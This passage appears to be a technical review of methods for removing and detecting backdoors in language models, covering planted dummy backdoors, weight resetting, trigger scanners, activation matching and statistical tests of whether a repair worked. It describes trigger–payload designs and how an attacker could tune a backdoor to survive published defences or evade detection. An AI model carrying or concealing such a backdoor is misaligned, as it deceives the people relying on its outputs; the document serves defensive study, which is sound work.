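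Planting the new backdoors in the first round unexpectedly replaces the attacker's payload with the defender's. In one case, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was judging the sentiment of film reviews, and the attacker's trigger made it begin its answer with "Aha". After the first round, the attacker's trigger produced the defender's planted answer, "What can I say?", and after the second the model answered normally. The proposed explanation is that the last-layer activity for all the triggers ends up in the same region, away from ordinary inputs, so whatever the defender teaches the model to do there also applies to the unknown trigger.

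The researchers tried three "Aha" triggers (a word, a phrase and a paragraph) on each of three models. Locphylax cut the average ASR from 94% or more to between 2.9% and 5.9%, while accuracy on clean reviews stayed about the same. Ordinary fine-tuning left the average between 41% and 90%. Locphylax also left an ASR of at most about 8% for backdoors that bypass safety training and for one that misclassifies news articles.

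In all these tests, the attacker's payload differed from the planted sentence. But the defender also had clean examples from the task the attacker had poisoned. An insurer could meet this condition for its main task because it has plenty of claim files. The condition would be harder to meet for a general assistant, whose backdoor might concern any task.

### Comparing several backdoored copies

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, use planted backdoors to find which parts of a model to reset. They liken this to immunisation, in which exposure to several variants of a virus teaches the body to recognise what they share.

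They first looked for the changes that a backdoor depends on. The backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat still worked after they undid the changes that poisoned training had made to the attention parts, but it stopped when they undid the changes to the feed-forward parts. They had to undo the feed-forward changes in at least twelve consecutive blocks, so the backdoor seemed to have many redundant copies. This fits poorly with Yu and colleagues' finding that a backdoor can depend on a few attention heads, although undoing a change is different from switching a head off.

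The defender then makes six backdoored copies of the suspect model, each with its own trigger and payload. One copy might respond to "PurpleWolf" with "You are garbage!", and another to "RedGhost" with "You are trash!" For each copy, the defender also trains a control model from the suspect model on the same clean examples, without the backdoor. Subtracting the control's weights from the backdoored copy's weights leaves the change that the planted backdoor caused. Because both started from the suspect model, anything the attacker planted in it largely cancels out, and the defender doesn't need a clean model for comparison.

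The method scores each channel, meaning one unit of a feed-forward part with its weights:

score = average size of the change + 0.01 × average agreement

The agreement between two copies is the cosine similarity of their changes, or zero if that similarity is negative. With two copies, a channel that changes by (0.3, 0.4) in both has an average change size of 0.5 and an agreement of 1, so it scores 0.51. If the second copy's change is instead (−0.3, −0.4), the agreement is zero and the score is 0.50.

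In practice, the size of the change contributes most to removing the backdoor. Against one refusal backdoor, choosing channels by size alone left an attack success rate of 10.3%, compared with 77% for agreement alone and 10.7% for the combined score. Agreement helped preserve the model's ordinary abilities, raising its average benchmark score by about half a point.

The defender resets the weights of the highest-scoring channels, 3% of them in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 8% in the 13-billion-parameter version, then fine-tunes the model on 200 clean examples. In the smaller model, this reduced the average attack success rate over five attacks from 28% to 2% for insults and from 82% to 7% for refusals. The larger model's refusal backdoors were harder to remove. They worked on 75% to 100% of triggered inputs before the repair and on 19% to 32% after it.

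Applying the method to a new model takes some tuning. Resetting feed-forward channels was not enough for Mistral-7B, so Li and Kim also disabled some attention heads. In a version that changed only a small set of added weights, the ASR was 53% with two heads disabled, 23% with four and 8% with eight. A defender without the trigger could not measure these rates and might stop at two heads. In the comparison by Kim, Lampos and Drayson, which calls this method BD-VAX, more than a quarter of triggered inputs still produced the payload.

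### When the attacker's payload is of another kind

In most of these successes, the defender had planted a backdoor with the same purpose as the attacker's. A real defender may guess that purpose wrongly. The table compares the results when the planted payload matched the attacker's and when it did not.

| Method and model | Planted payload | Attacker's payload | ASR before removal | ASR after removal |
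|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy backdoor, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answers | Harmful answers | 77% | 1% |
| Dummy backdoor, Llama-3.1-8B | Insult | Harmful answers | 80% | 62% |
| Immunisation, Llama-2-7B | Refusals | Refusals | 99% | 8% |
| Immunisation, Llama-2-7B | Insults | Refusals | 99% | 84% |
| Locphylax, Qwen2.5-7B | "What can I say" | "Aha" before the answer | 99% | 4% |

The dummy backdoor and the immunisation method both largely failed when the payloads were of different kinds. After the dummy was removed, the unknown backdoor's attack success rate was 48% on Qwen and 84% on Mistral, where it had not fallen at all. The planted trigger worked at most 2% of the time in all three models, so a defender who could test only that trigger would have thought the repair had succeeded.

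Li and Kim's purification method doesn't require knowledge of the trigger, but it is not entirely "without prior knowledge", as their paper's title puts it. It worked well against unfamiliar triggers when the payload was similar. Channels chosen with one kind of insult attack also worked against four others, cutting the success rate of the most effective one from 60% to 5%. Li and Kim conclude that the planted backdoors have to come from the same kind of task as the unknown one.

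Locphylax succeeded where the dummy tests failed, perhaps because of the order of training. In the failed tests, the models learned the attacker's backdoor and the dummy together, so each trigger kept its own payload. Locphylax adds its backdoors afterwards, and they take over the attacker's trigger before the second round begins. If this explains its success, the dummy method might also handle a mismatched payload better when the defender adds the dummy to a finished model. Iwahana and colleagues tested mismatched payloads only in models that learned both backdoors together.

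The kind of request may also matter. The insult dummy used harmless requests, while the attacker's backdoor worked on harmful ones, so removing the dummy never trained the model to refuse a harmful request containing an odd word. Locphylax, by contrast, corrected the model on the same task the attacker had poisoned.

However, similar requests do not guarantee transfer. Bouger and colleagues used ordinary web text for every backdoor, and the fixed sentences still survived most of the other removals. Their results also suggest that people would be poor judges of which payloads are similar. Teaching a model to ignore a trigger for capital letters also stopped it from switching into French, which few defenders would have guessed.

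### What the defender still has to guess

For now, a defender can often remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger, but probably needs a good idea of its payload. Active scoping, which removes particular unwanted capabilities, also requires guessing the payload. Passive scoping and removing tools require no guess about the backdoor, so capability dropping keeps part of its advantage.

A correct guess about the payload is more useful in backdoor removal, though. If the insurer suspects malicious code, it can plant and remove a code backdoor and still have a model that can program. If it suspects false repair estimates, which active scoping can't prevent, it can add an odd phrase to several hundred old claim files, train the model to misstate the estimates in them, and then train it on the correct summaries.

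The insurer could also guess at several payloads. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting dummy backdoors for a variety of tasks and removing them together, though they warn that this might make the model less useful. At about eight minutes per dummy, computing time would hardly be an obstacle, but the list of possible payloads is endless. Removing a dummy that inflates estimates might not remove a backdoor that leaves out a claimant's earlier claims, and the insurer could not tell in advance whether it would.

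Attackers who know about these defences may be harder to stop. Iwahana and colleagues argue that attackers would find it difficult to prepare for the method, because the defender chooses and plants the dummy only after receiving the model. But an attacker could test the published method on a private copy of the model with various dummies, and keep changing the backdoor until it survived most of them. Zhan and colleagues showed that attackers can prepare a backdoor to survive ordinary fine-tuning.

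*Backdoor Collapse* includes a limited test of this kind, using a backdoor that makes the model refuse first and then give the harmful answer. Locphylax reduced its ASR to zero on two models, but there were only 26 samples. The attacker had also changed only where the payload appears, without trying to keep the activity that the trigger causes inside the model away from the activity caused by the planted triggers.

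## How to tell whether a removal has worked

Suppose the insurer discovers the odd phrase in a fraudulent claim and retrains its summariser to ignore the phrase. It then tests the summariser by inserting the phrase into 1,000 old claim files. Every summary is correct, so the measured attack success rate (ASR) is zero, but the true rate may be higher.

If the payload appears on each file with probability p, and the files are independent, the chance of seeing no payload in 1,000 files is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

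(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The insurer can therefore be fairly confident that the payload appears on fewer than about 0.3% of such files. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same limit, so if the payload appears in none of 100 tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. For Locphylax's zero in 26 samples, the rate could be as high as 11%. Even at 0.3%, someone who files 50 triggered claims has about a 14% chance of at least one success.

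The calculation is valid only if the files are independent. The insurer may learn little more from a thousand files made by changing the names in ten letters than from ten files. The bound also applies only to this trigger on this kind of input. For example, Kim and colleagues' code backdoor could have scored near zero, even before any repair, on 1,000 triggered prompts that didn't ask for code. If the model has a second backdoor with a different trigger, the test doesn't measure it.

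### When the score misses the payload

The test must also detect the payload when it appears. Researchers often search the output for one exact string, so if the model produces a slightly different one, they wrongly count the backdoor as removed.

A replication posted on the LessWrong forum in 2026 used Yu and colleagues' code and the same two chat models to repeat part of their work tracing backdoors to attention heads. The backdoor made the models answer every triggered request with a fixed apology and refusal. The replication tested both of the original remedies, switching off the most important heads and subtracting a "backdoor vector" from the model's activity, and got attack success rates broadly similar to those in the original work. It then used another language model to sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused.

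| Model | Remedy | Reduction according to the ASR | Reduction after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Switching off 32 heads | 30% | 1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Subtracting the vector | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Subtracting the vector | 75% | 28% |

With 32 heads switched off, 58 of Llama's 256 answers began with some version of "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". The exact-string test counted all 58 as successful removals, although the user still got no help.

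For the vector, the replication used a behavioural score:

behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal) / (share expected without the backdoor)

After the vector was subtracted, Llama gave good answers to 30.5% of triggered requests, compared with an expected 65.6%. The score is 1 − 30.5/65.6, or about 54%, so the backdoor was still spoiling more than half of the answers that should have been good.

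Choosing the layer with the lowest ASR would also have put the repair in the wrong place. In Llama, the ASR was lowest when the vector was subtracted at layer 20, but 69.5% of the answers there were slight rewordings of a single refusal. Subtracting it at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers. When heads were switched off, both models began to do worse on ordinary requests before or as soon as the backdoor weakened, which the ASR does not measure.

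These results fit the original figures better than one might expect. Yu and colleagues say in their summary that switching off about 3% of heads reduces the ASR by over 90%, but their own results for the fixed refusal are much weaker. With 32 heads off, the ASR fell from 100% to 69.5% in Llama and only to 90.6% in Qwen. The reductions of over 90% come from Llama's other two backdoors, which make the model mislabel news articles and comply with harmful requests. No backdoor in Qwen weakened by more than about two thirds. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the conference version by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, repeats the 90% figure in its abstract.

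The replication tested the payload on which switching off heads had already worked worst, so its 1% shouldn't be applied to the others. It covers two fairly old models, and its grades come from a language model. The replication's author checked 280 of the grades by hand and agreed with 91%, then reviewed the disagreements and estimated the grader's accuracy at about 95%. That is enough to support a gap as large as the one between 95% and 46%.

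The replication seems to overgeneralise when it calls this a fundamental flaw in how researchers evaluate backdoor removal. The problem comes from matching an exact string and ignoring what the model writes instead. Iwahana and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes mathematics answers wrong, and they avoided the problem by measuring how often the answers were right again.

The insurer can also run each claim file twice, with and without the trigger phrase, and compare the summaries. If the repair estimate changes, the trigger still has an effect. This comparison works for any payload that changes the summary, including one nobody thought to search for.

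### Altered triggers

A repair trained on one exact phrase may teach the model to ignore only that phrase, so the tests should include altered versions of it. Experiments on unrepaired models suggest which alterations to try.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues measured how much of a trigger is needed to activate a backdoor. They tested random selections of a trigger's tokens on new prompts, using 100 selections for each possible length. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, one token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Three or more tokens often activated it in Llama-3.1-8B, while fragments were less likely to do so in Phi-4-mini. The researchers found no clear relation between model size and how easily fragments activated the backdoor.

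Li and colleagues found that quite different strings can set off the same backdoor, and that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference. The insurer should therefore test parts of the phrase, paraphrases of it and different positions in the file, and calculate a separate bound for each. If it pools the results, a hundred failures of harmless variants could hide one variant that still works.

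An attacker can make these tests less informative. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that further training could make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger. Some triggers also have no wording to alter. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, so the insurer would have to test long and short files. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier attacks that a list of altered phrases would not find, in which the trigger is the act of fine-tuning the model or a set of short strings spread over a conversation.

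### Evidence that a function is gone

If the insurer has removed the model's ability to program, the test is whether anyone can still get a working program out of it, with or without a trigger. One working program shows that the removal failed, but a hundred failed requests are only weak evidence that it worked. For instance, ordinary questions would not expose the compromised unlearning described by Shang and colleagues.

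The tester therefore has to try hard to bring the function back. The obvious way is to prompt the model with direct requests, worked examples or jailbreaks. But the worst behaviour found with prompts is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do, since a better prompt may exist. Model-tampering tests go further by changing the model's weights, or its internal activity while it runs.

A 2025 comparison tested leading methods for removing harmful capabilities against five attacks that use only the input and six that tamper with the model. Fine-tuning undid the best unlearning methods within 16 steps. The methods' resistance to the attacks varied along only a few dimensions, so results from some attacks are quite informative about the others.

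The third finding matters most for the insurer, because it makes tampering a useful test even when the real attacker can only send text. Success at tampering predicted how well new input attacks would work, and tended to overestimate it. A prompt affects a model by changing its internal activity, and a tester who can alter that activity directly has more ways to restore a capability than a claimant does. If tampering doesn't restore the model's ability to program, a claim letter probably won't either.

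This is only an observed pattern, though, and it concerns ordinary attacks on capabilities. A backdoor's trigger might succeed where an ordinary prompt would fail, because the attacker has trained the model to respond to it. The safest course is to test the removed function with any known trigger as well.

If 16 steps of fine-tuning restore the model's ability to program, the insurer can't say the skill was erased, but a claimant may still be unable to restore it with a letter.

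Fine-tuning can also teach a removed skill again from scratch, which would make a successful removal look like a failure. The tester needs a comparison model that never had the skill and receives the same training. If the altered model regains the skill much faster than the comparison model learns it, the removal was probably incomplete. A simpler check is to fine-tune on material that doesn't contain the removed knowledge, as Łucki and colleagues did with their ten examples.

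A tool needs none of this, since the insurer can simply try to call it with the model's own credentials.

### Searching for triggers nobody knows

The tests on triggers all start from one that the defender has. A scanner tries to find one. The scanner from Microsoft needs the model's weights but no further training, and Bullwinkel and colleagues describe four steps:

1. They give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples when prompted this way, trigger included.
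2. They look for strings that recur in these outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. They put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and score each piece, keeping the ten best.
4. They check whether any of the ten changes the model's answers in a suspicious way.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three quantities, averaged over the prompts:

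loss = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · log-probability of the usual answer

Attention here means how much the words of the prompt attend to the candidate string. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and γ, δ and ζ are the weights. A real trigger should make all three weighted quantities low, because a backdoored model tends to process the trigger apart from the rest of the prompt, writes a more predictable output and becomes less likely to give its usual answer. The full score has extra terms to rule out strings that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.

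The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that prints a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with one that writes insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. By the same calculation as for the claim files, zero in 13 is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 21%, so the result is encouraging but is weak evidence of how many false alarms the scanner would raise in a large public collection of models. When the scanner missed a backdoor, it had either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or ranked it outside the top ten.

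Bullwinkel and colleagues' method searches for triggers without assuming any knowledge of the trigger or the payload, but its last step tests for specific kinds of payload. One test looks for fixed outputs. Another looks for insecure code, and flags a model if a candidate string at least doubles the rate of vulnerable programs. To detect a backdoor that inflates repair estimates, the insurer would have to think of a separate test. The method also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples, and the experiments covered only fixed-trigger backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

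Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do without memorisation. They take a clean public model, the reference, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. They then look for prompts on which the two models still differ:

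score(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(r_l(x), s_l(x))]

where r_l(x) and s_l(x) are the reference's and the suspect's activity at layer l on the prompt's last token. To compare subjects, they average the score over groups of ten prompts and calculate

z = (group average − average on harmless prompts) / (standard deviation on harmless prompts)

One test model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. A group of prompts that merely mention Harry Potter scored z = 6.06, and a group expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored z = 2.74. Neither group sets off the backdoor, but a person reading the highest-scoring groups could work out roughly what does. The method's main attraction is that the defender only has to test prompts similar to the trigger.

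On prompts that contained the trigger, z was between 7 and 205 for all eight backdoored models. A defender wouldn't have those prompts, so these figures aren't a detection rate. The method ranks 518 groups, so about 26 will always be in the top 5%, whether or not the model has a backdoor. In a control with no planted behaviour, three of the four highest groups fell far down the ranking when the researchers repeated the matching with different prompts. Repeating the procedure may therefore help to separate a backdoor from noise, but no one has measured the false positive rate.

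The method suits triggers that have a meaning, because ordinary prompts don't resemble an arbitrary string. Haselhorst and colleagues still detected a problem in two models whose backdoors bypass safety training, because groups of harmful requests scored high. A backdoor that produces a false repair estimate in response to an odd phrase might leave no such trace. The reference model must also be clean, since a backdoor present in both models would tend to cancel out.

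They also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter backdoor while keeping the model's activity close to that of the original public model. In one setting, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, and the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place, where someone reading only the top ten would miss it. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but an attacker with many attempts might accept a 48% success rate in return for being harder to detect. The experiment covered one backdoor, and the researchers call the analysis preliminary.

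Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a well-made backdoor without knowing its payload, the behaviour it is meant to produce. Many harmless instructions work much like backdoors, such as "Respond Spanish:", which makes a model answer in Spanish. Even when they knew the payload, they found it hard to recover triggers. When they tried thousands of tokens on models with a backdoor that stops them from refusing requests, many tokens that nobody had planted had the same effect. Their best method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, while two methods that optimise a prompt never did. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* similarly reports that some techniques flag poisoned models across a benchmark, but none reliably reveals the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues could reconstruct meaningful triggers from a known payload in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

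A search can find unusual behaviour without prior knowledge, but someone needs some idea of the harm to judge whether that behaviour is malicious. If a scan finds a working trigger, the insurer can test and repair the model against it. Finding nothing is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, particularly after a repair, which might have stopped the model from leaking its poisoned examples without disabling the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not study repaired models.

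### What to measure before and after

A deployer needs four measurements, taken on the same material before and after the change.

| Measurement | What to run | What a good result looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered behaviour | The same inputs with and without each known trigger, altered trigger and scanner candidate | The trigger no longer changes the answer |
| Elicited capability | Direct requests, examples in the prompt, jailbreaks and brief fine-tuning | After capability dropping, no better than a model that never had the function; after backdoor removal, unchanged |
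| Clean utility | Real tasks without a trigger, graded for correctness | No loss beyond what the deployment can tolerate |
| Refusal | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that resemble them | No more harmful answers and no more needless refusals |

Measurements taken before the removal matter as much as those taken after it. If a supposed trigger never worked, an ASR of zero afterwards is not evidence that the removal succeeded. The model may also have answered ordinary requests poorly before the removal. In the LessWrong replication, the backdoored models were expected to give good answers to only 66% and 74% of requests without a trigger, so 100% would not be a fair standard for a repaired model.

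Refusal needs its own row because general benchmarks don't measure it. They would not have shown the rise in harmful answers that NEEDLE caused in one Gemma model.

If the insurer has no trigger for the first row, it could plant a backdoor in a copy of the model, with a payload unlike any used in the repair, and apply the same repair to the copy. If the planted backdoor survives, the insurer should not trust the repair. If it disappears, the insurer has some evidence that the repair removes backdoors of that kind, but the attacker's backdoor may be of a different kind.

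All four measurements should come from the model that will actually read the claims, after any fine-tuning and compression.
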